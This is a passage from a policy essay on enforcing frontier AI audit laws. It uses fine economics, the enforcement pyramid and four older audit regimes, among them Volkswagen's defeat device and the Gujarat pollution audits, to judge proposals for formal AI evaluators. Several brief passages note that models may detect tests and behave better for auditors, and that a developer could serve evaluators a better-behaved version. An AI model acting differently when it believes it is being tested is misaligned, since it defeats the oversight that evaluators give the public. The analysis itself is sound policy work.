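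Delay may also cost a leading developer much more than $10 million a day. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That half comes to nearly $300 million a day. Older models would keep earning money during a delay, but much of the new capacity might earn less than planned. If a delay cost Anthropic $50 million a day, avoiding 60 days of it would save the company $3 billion, so even a $2.4 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would be too small to outweigh the gain.

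### What the calculation leaves out

Authorities rarely impose the maximum. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, but Ireland's regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in 2023, a little over 1% of the company's revenue for the previous year. If the Commission fined the invented developer a quarter of the maximum, the expected cost of refusing would fall from $600 million to $150 million.

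The size of the penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations, as in California's suit against OpenAI. A court in Illinois could treat 60 days of refusal as one violation or as 60. The maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so 60 violations could cost a developer $178 million. It would take about 400 violations to match the European fine.

Litigation can take years, and the developer can use the money in the meantime. If it can earn 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine paid after four years costs it the equivalent of about $820 million today. The developer may also exhaust the authority into accepting a smaller settlement.

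Reputational damage and liability increase the incentive to comply. The European fine breaks even in the example, so losing a single large customer could make compliance the more profitable choice. With a $1 million penalty, lost business and lawsuits would have to cost the developer about $1.2 billion each time it was punished to have the same effect.

A purely financial calculation may also underestimate how much executives dislike a scandal. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes interviews at large companies that had been publicly accused of wrongdoing. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their company's.

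### Why not simply raise the maximum?

Raising a maximum fine costs a legislature almost nothing, but raising the chance of punishment requires investigators and lawyers. Becker thought this created political pressure to spend little on enforcement and punish severely the few offenders it caught. In his model, halving the probability of punishment and doubling the fine makes no difference to an offender who is indifferent to risk. But he recognised that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment seems excessive, so a higher fine can make conviction less likely.

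Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed an enforcement pyramid to deal with this problem. The regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. The regulator becomes more lenient again when the company cooperates. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

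The severe steps make the mild ones more effective. A company that expects to lose its licence if it keeps refusing has good reason to respond to the first letter. But the regulator also needs the steps in between. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Using that power against a minor offence is politically impossible, and the station knows this. In Becker's terms, the penalty (f) is enormous, but the probability of receiving it (p) is close to zero.

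Under a single fixed penalty, a company may also do better by holding out and bargaining than by complying at once, even when compliance is worth its cost. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty or more frequent inspections, waiting becomes less attractive.

Another argument for starting gently is that companies do not respond only to money. Braithwaite observed inspections and interviewed managers in nursing homes, mines and drug companies. He found that some managers cared mostly about profit, some about their patients or workers, and many about both at different times. Managers who care mostly about profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but punishing immediately may lose the goodwill of those who care about their patients or workers. An American price control official in the Second World War estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and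 the other 75% would probably obey if the threat to the 5% was credible.

A regulator can sometimes bluff. In an earlier study by Keith Hawkins, British water pollution inspectors confronted polluters with the prospect of an unpleasant prosecution, although the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country such as the United States. It would probably work even less well on an AI developer whose lawyers can look up the $1 million maximum penalty.

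The European Commission already has most of the powers in the pyramid. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official whose developer rejected an IVO's correction would have few options between persuasion and an emergency order, much like the broadcasting regulator. The state AI laws have a gap at the top instead, because a large developer can easily afford their maximum penalties. None of these laws requires developers to hold a licence, so the closest equivalent to revoking one, at the top of the pyramid, is an order that keeps a model off the market or out of use.

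### Does escalation work?

The best quantitative evidence on escalating penalties comes from American air pollution law. The Environmental Protection Agency classes repeat offenders as high-priority violators, who face closer scrutiny and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled how factories decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep the damage the same.

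These figures come from simulating a different policy, so they depend on the simulation being accurate. They support harsher treatment of repeat offenders more directly than they support persuasion as a first step. Regulators also have much better measurements of pollution than of most dangers from AI models.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a systematic review, found 24 cases in which researchers had directly observed how responsive regulation, the broader approach that includes the pyramid, performed. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials used it and what else was changing. The successes included higher sales tax revenue in Florida and greater energy savings by Chinese firms, but half of the positive results were not quantified. Many of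 the studies also took place within five years of the policy change, perhaps too soon to see its full effect.

The same review suggests that escalation works better when a regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly and when those companies know it will follow through. Leading AI developers meet the first condition because there are few of them and they release models often. The second is unproven, since the Commission has not yet fined a developer under the AI Act.

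Escalation can also fail if inspectors apply it inconsistently, pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones, or become so formal that companies stop cooperating. Outside groups tend to report violations that are easy to see, and these may be minor. For AI, a regulator could spend its time on late model cards while a serious weakness in an internal system goes unreported. A right of access would help evaluators look for such weaknesses, but they would still have to decide which findings were worth an official's attention.

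Moving up the pyramid also takes time. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and a regulator that began with a letter about one model might still be waiting for an adequate reply when the next one came out. That delay is tolerable for a late report or an incomplete document. But if a model might help someone cause a catastrophe, the regulator may have to start near the top, because the harm could already have happened by the time the developer has ignored two warnings.

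## What does the record of other audit regimes show?

The AI laws are too new to show whether outside checks will give authorities findings they can act on, so this section looks at four older audit regimes, listed in the table. They differ in the legal status of the people who did the checking and in who paid them.

| Case | Who did the checking | Who chose and paid them | Their legal status | Who could punish |
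|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | University engineers | A nonprofit | None | Federal and California regulators, courts |
| Factory pollution in Gujarat, India | Private audit firms | The factory, except in an experiment | Certified by the state, and the audit was compulsory | The state pollution board |
| Enron's accounts | Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm | Enron | Licensed, and the audit was compulsory | Securities regulators, courts |
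| Automated hiring in New York City | Private bias auditors | The employer | No licence, but the audit is compulsory | A city agency |

The Gujarat experiment deserves the most weight because it is the only one of the four cases with a control group. The Volkswagen and Enron cases are famous because they ended in disaster for the companies, so we can learn little from them about how often such checks succeed or fail.

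### Volkswagen

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. (CARB is the California Air Resources Board, and the EPA is the federal Environmental Protection Agency.)

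The regulators had a clear standard and heavy sanctions, but for years they did not notice Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The EPA relied largely on manufacturers to test their own cars after sale, and tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*. The software in Volkswagen's cars was written to pass laboratory tests.

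Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them after reports that some European diesels polluted much more on the road than in tests. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get hold of a car. They also tested a BMW diesel that met its emissions targets, which made it hard to argue that the limits were technically unachievable.

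Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to the government's complaint as reported by Automotive Fleet. For most of the next eighteen months, the company blamed technical faults, and it offered a voluntary recall to fix them. California's engineers tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators on September 3, 2015, according to CARB (2015).

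The EPA and CARB then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the readings. They had this power, which the university engineers lacked, because every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen confessed only after that warning.

Volkswagen could not sell the new cars until regulators certified them, so each month of evasion threatened its sales. To impose a fine, the regulators would first have had to prove a violation. Certification was probably not the only pressure on Volkswagen, because by the summer of 2015 CARB also had its own test results, which were harder to explain away than a university study.

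Volkswagen agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion in June 2016, mostly to buy back cars. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties for a scheme that covered about 590,000 cars in the United States.

The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* shows how prosecutors reached the criminal part of that sum, $2.8 billion. They estimated that Volkswagen had caused a financial loss of $8.5 billion, for which the sentencing guidelines set a minimum fine of $17.1 billion. Volkswagen got about 20% off for cooperating and a credit of $11 billion for its civil settlements. A penalty tied to the loss can grow with the offence, unlike the fixed maximums in the American state laws on AI. It works less well for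 a near miss, such as an escaped agent that happens to do little damage.

In the United States, the missing step was detecting the cheating. Regulators could have road-tested the same cars years earlier, and once they knew what to look for, they quickly found more cheating. Within two months, CARB had used unusual test cycles to catch similar behaviour in Volkswagen's larger diesel engines.

Europe's emissions standards applied only when a car was produced, and its rules did not include the American system of testing cars already on the road. Volkswagen reportedly installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide. Only about one in twenty of these were American, yet American regulators got the company to confess. European reports of high road emissions had not led to a confession, perhaps because no authority there had comparable powers over cars already in use.

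### Factory pollution in Gujarat

Volkswagen's critics had no legal status. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had ample legal status, but their reports were mostly useless until someone changed how they got their work.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

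*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements and made up the numbers.

Working with the pollution board, the researchers took 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

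- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

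Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

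The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations where the factory had not hired them, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors moving to the better-paid work. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

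Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, gives the drop as 28%. The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. If their readings are capped, the drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

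Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The way the board chose penalties probably explains this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up over 70% of its actions when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when factories were less than 50% over it. Accurate audits thus seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories risked a serious penalty.

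Before the experiment, the audits did not report honest findings, so the board distrusted them and hardly read them. Manufacturers went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that nobody used the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court refused and ordered the board to make sure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives", according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Some parts would probably fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee without repeat checks could take the money without doing better work, and one who faced checks but needed the factory's business would still have a reason to be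 lenient.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. The board approved the changes in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research.

India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report normally prevails, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out. This protects the public against a lenient auditor, but it also lets an official who favours a factory overrule an honest auditor. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audits.

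### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Most proposals for AI auditors borrow from financial auditing. In that field's best-known failure, the auditor had nearly everything that evaluators such as METR lack. American law required Enron, an energy company, to have its accounts audited. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had access to the books and detailed accounting standards, and it could refuse to approve the accounts, which would have alarmed investors at once.

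Andersen approved the accounts anyway. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Much of the trouble came from partnerships that Enron had used to keep debts and losses off its books.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client and decided to do so. According to notes of the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took one of its own accounting specialists, Carl Bass, off Enron matters. Bass had correctly objected to some of Enron's methods, but Enron had enough influence to get him moved.

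Andersen itself faced no effective check. Large accounting firms reviewed one another, and a rival, Deloitte, gave Andersen a favourable review around the time of Enron's collapse. The penalty came only after the damage. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

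The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 was meant to fix both weaknesses. It moved responsibility for hiring and paying the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step down after five years. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB registers audit firms, can fine or ban them, and inspects the largest every year.

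Congress still lets a company pick and pay its auditor, though a committee of the company's board now makes the decision. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, and that Congress did not adopt the idea. In every audit market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited party directly hired the auditor.

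The inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments, including China's, long kept the PCAOB from inspecting auditors on their territory. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

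The inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the typical audit is presumably better. Insufficient evidence also does not mean that the accounts were false.

Auditors have also cheated on the inspections. KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of them through former PCAOB staff it had hired. Its employees reviewed the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Gujarat's repeat checks probably had to come as a surprise for the same reason.

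At Enron, as in Gujarat, auditors had full legal standing but did not report honest findings. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### New York City's law on automated hiring

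Local Law 144 is the closest of the four to AI regulation. Since July 5, 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs in New York City have had to commission an annual independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties range from $500 to $1,500, and each day of using an unaudited tool can count as a new violation.

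The central measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence under ordinary discrimination law.

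In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that a manager who glances at the scores takes its tool outside the rules.

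Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for published audits, through early November 2024, but found little more. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies appeared in them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law, and New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Both offices looked at the same 32 companies. The department found one case of possible non-compliance and the comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* adds that the department did not identify any actual violations in the whole period.

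The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them out, and employers who break the law leave out the notice that would have told them.

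The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of his 13 recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Almost every part of this regime was weak. The standard tells an employer what to measure but not what result is acceptable, nobody had an easy way to discover a missing audit, and complaints seldom reached the department. The fines are also small, though this hardly mattered because the city was not imposing any. A legislature that requires audits without funding anyone to look for missing ones should expect similar results.

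### Would the lessons hold for AI developers?

Some of New York's problems would be much smaller for frontier AI. The city has thousands of employers to watch, while there are so few leading AI developers that an authority would notice at once if one failed to file an audit. But developers would still make many of the judgments about what the rules cover. OpenAI made such a judgment when it interpreted how its own framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, much as an employer might decide that the rules don't cover its software.

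Volkswagen's case applies best to models on public sale, which outsiders can test without an invitation. They have no comparable way to test an unreleased model. Even with public models, AI evaluators are in a weaker position than the West Virginia engineers. Volkswagen did not know who was driving its cars, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see which account is sending the questions and could in principle serve an evaluator a better-behaved version. A model may also detect a test and change its behaviour without anyone at the company having intended it.

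AI authorities also lack the regulators' most effective power against Volkswagen. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw an AI model, but it has to make a case for doing so, whereas the EPA could simply decline to issue a certificate. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create something closer to the EPA's power in the United States by requiring approval before release.

The lesson from Gujarat and Enron about who hires the auditor is the best supported, but lawmakers have mostly ignored it. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Both include conflict-of-interest rules that would help, but Gujarat also had strict rules on paper. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways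 to pay auditors. A central fund looks feasible because a few very rich companies could finance it through a levy that is tiny relative to their finances.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but perhaps only a handful of organisations could review a frontier developer's practices in depth, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. A new team also needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a lot of time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. An authority could do this and choose the evaluator directly instead of by lottery. The developer would still lose the power to dismiss a critic, which may be the most important part of the reform.

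Assigned AI evaluators would still have some reasons to be lenient. An auditor in Gujarat sent to one of several hundred factories might never return to that factory, but an AI evaluator would keep dealing with the same few companies, and might want research access, free computing credits or a future job from them.

Repeat checks would in one way be easier for AI than for factories in India, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and a second evaluator can run the same test on it months later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings. Deciding what counts as the right answer would be harder for AI. Gujarat limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone used the same procedure to measure them. AI evaluators often have no agreed procedure, as METR's widely varying estimates of GPT-5.6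 Sol's time horizon showed. If an evaluator's bonus depended on matching a second team's figure, the surest way to earn it would be to guess which method the other team would choose. Paying for accuracy makes more sense for plain questions of fact, such as whether the developer ran a test it had promised or used the safeguards it described.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could begin by checking whether auditors disclose their limits and keep proper records, which does not require agreement on how safe a model must be. But revoking accreditation, its strongest sanction, would be hard to use if there were few auditors. Andersen's collapse cut the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, which has given regulators reason to hesitate before destroying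 another. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer and one were banned for a bad audit, the other two might not have enough staff to take over its work.

Even a well-designed audit system would be hard to evaluate. Duflo and colleagues could measure pollution, so they knew that more honest reports had led to cleaner factories. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that an audit prevented, and there are too few leading developers to put half of them under a new system and compare. Researchers could still test whether a new system makes reports more honest by randomising claims instead of companies. Developers make dozens of checkable statements with every release. Some could be randomly allocated to evaluators the developer chose and the rest to evaluators assigned to it. A second team could then re-check a random sample of the statements that each kind of evaluator approved.

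## What speaks against giving evaluators formal power?

Investors trusted Enron's accounts partly because a licensed auditor had approved them. A careless official audit of an AI developer could mislead people in the same way, perhaps more than a voluntary review that readers know to treat with caution. This risk counts against formal status itself, because even a well-drafted law would carry it. Most other objections are to particular clauses, such as who picks the evaluator or what an approval entitles the developer to, and a legislature could meet them by changing those clauses.

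### Audits without agreed standards

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups think AI auditing is too new for the law to rely on. They called the field "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They wanted clear standards first, and legal consequences for auditors who behave badly.

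Groups that favour outside assessment share some of these doubts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. One reason is that models can behave differently depending on who they think is testing them. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's staff. The effect was small on average, but a model might also behave better for an official auditor.

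If a law requires audits before anyone has good methods, auditors will probably just check documents, because that is what they can check. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, which included annual audits. She points out that such an audit, as in Illinois, would check whether the developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

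But while lawmakers wait for standards, firms have little reason to train auditors for audits that nobody has to buy. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. That requirement disappeared, as did similar ones in several other California bills, and by July 2026 the state had enacted no such requirement. In 2024 Anthropic argued that the way to find out what works was to build a trial version and learn from it. By June 2026 its chief executive wanted outside testing to be compulsory.

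A legislature could start by giving evaluators formal power over factual questions that auditors can already answer, and leave judgements about acceptable risk as published opinions. That would address most of the objection that standards are immature, but people could still read "complied with its framework" as "safe".

### Who would trust the evaluators?

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, according to Curi. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Developers and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to evaluating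 models.

The complaint about effective altruism is that evaluators who believe AI could destroy humanity may be too harsh on developers. Critics sometimes accuse the same people of being too lenient because they need developers' goodwill. A disclosure form can't settle this dispute, but it helps if a team with different sympathies can repeat the work and reach the same result.

Financial and career ties are easier to regulate, though the field's own rules are loose. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or hope to. METR answered "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman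 found the talks in METR's own disclosures, but the standard's question did not cover them.

AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

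Other fields have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Barring AI evaluators for that long after such a tie would probably exclude many of the people who know the companies best. American cardiology associations compromise by letting guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule, someone who had just left OpenAI could explain its systems to an evaluation team but not sign the findings.

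Auditors who work inside a company may also come to see things as its staff do. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all, because receiving a million documents can be as useless as receiving none.

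This is a good reason not to license the present groups automatically, but it doesn't justify keeping evaluators informal, because they already have the same ties and no regulator can disqualify them.

### Licences, secrecy and the fight over publication

Licensing evaluators lets the government decide who counts as an expert. A developer that already has an official auditor could also use that as an excuse to turn away its critics.

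California's SB 813 shows how this might happen. Its 2025 version required the attorney general to designate at least one private body to certify AI systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, estimated that only a handful of groups would qualify, including itself, and opponents were not sure that any group besides Fathom would.

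Formal status might also bring confidentiality duties that silence people who can now speak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms at OpenAI a year ago. Evaluators needed the company's approval to publish if they tested a model before release, but not if they tested a released model on their own. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards. A badly written licence could extend the approval requirement to all of an evaluator's work.

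But developers also restrict publication without any licensing law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. Because the field is so small, the ban would leave each developer with fewer people to choose from.

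Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms until they know its models. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts were large. Both companies dispute how much control they wanted, but confirm that they keep some.

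The companies' concern is legitimate but hard to satisfy, because the facts a rival would most like to know are often the ones that show how dangerous a model is. METR ran into this problem in November, when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. Anthropic's proposed law would forbid evaluators to disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would otherwise leave them generally free to publish, including their views on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. A law like this would protect evaluators better than a contract that the company can decline to renew. Someone would still have to decide what is confidential, and Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and naming an adjudicator to settle disputes over redactions.

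### The liability shield that California dropped

An official approval can protect a developer in court. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a company sued over an injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that a designated body had certified the AI system involved. The defence failed only if the company had caused the harm intentionally. Certification was voluntary, and the bill offered this protection as an incentive to seek it.

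The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation, but that would not help the family.

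The shield would also have weakened developers' incentive to fix faults. Suppose that after certification, a developer discovers a flaw that would cost $20 million to repair and cause $50 million in damages if left alone. Repairing it would save the company $30 million without the shield but lose it $20 million with the shield, unless the flaw endangers the certificate. The committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers.

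Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date better than a government agency could. That is a fair argument for using experts, but it doesn't justify making injured people bear the losses from the experts' mistakes.

Consumer lawyers and civil society groups opposed the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill, even though it offered companies near-immunity. The Chamber disliked vague terms such as "heightened care", and both groups objected to the lack of a role for industry.

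In response to the committee's concerns, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. This gave developers little extra protection, because the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. By July 2026 the presumption was gone too. The reason is less clear, but perhaps nobody thought it worth defending. Under the amendments agreed that month, an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

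The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for roughly this outcome. A court can already consider whether a company met a sensible standard, and a thorough audit would help the company show that it had. The objection therefore defeats the case for the shield but not the case for official evaluation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

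### Political control

Governments may also misuse the power to test models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, supposedly an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* described growing confusion in the industry after the government intervened in the release of GPT-5.6. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its review framework.

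All this happened under voluntary arrangements. A statute might reduce the abuse by making officials publish their criteria, give reasons, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court. But a statute with real sanctions would also give current officials and every later administration more power to abuse, and no drafting can remove that risk entirely.

If officials could restrict a model only after an independent evaluator had found a danger, it would be harder for them to punish a company for annoying the president. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without such a finding. That is faster in an emergency, but a few days' exception to the evaluator requirement might be enough.

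### Cost and delay

Smaller companies worry that only the largest can afford compliance. Khan describes audits and tests before release as a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it starts to compete with the leaders. The direct cost looks manageable for the companies covered by the state laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic audit is $600,000, about 0.1% of that threshold. But the estimate excludes the value of lost time, and a deeper audit would cost more. A law that applied to every company with a chatbot would be much harder to defend.

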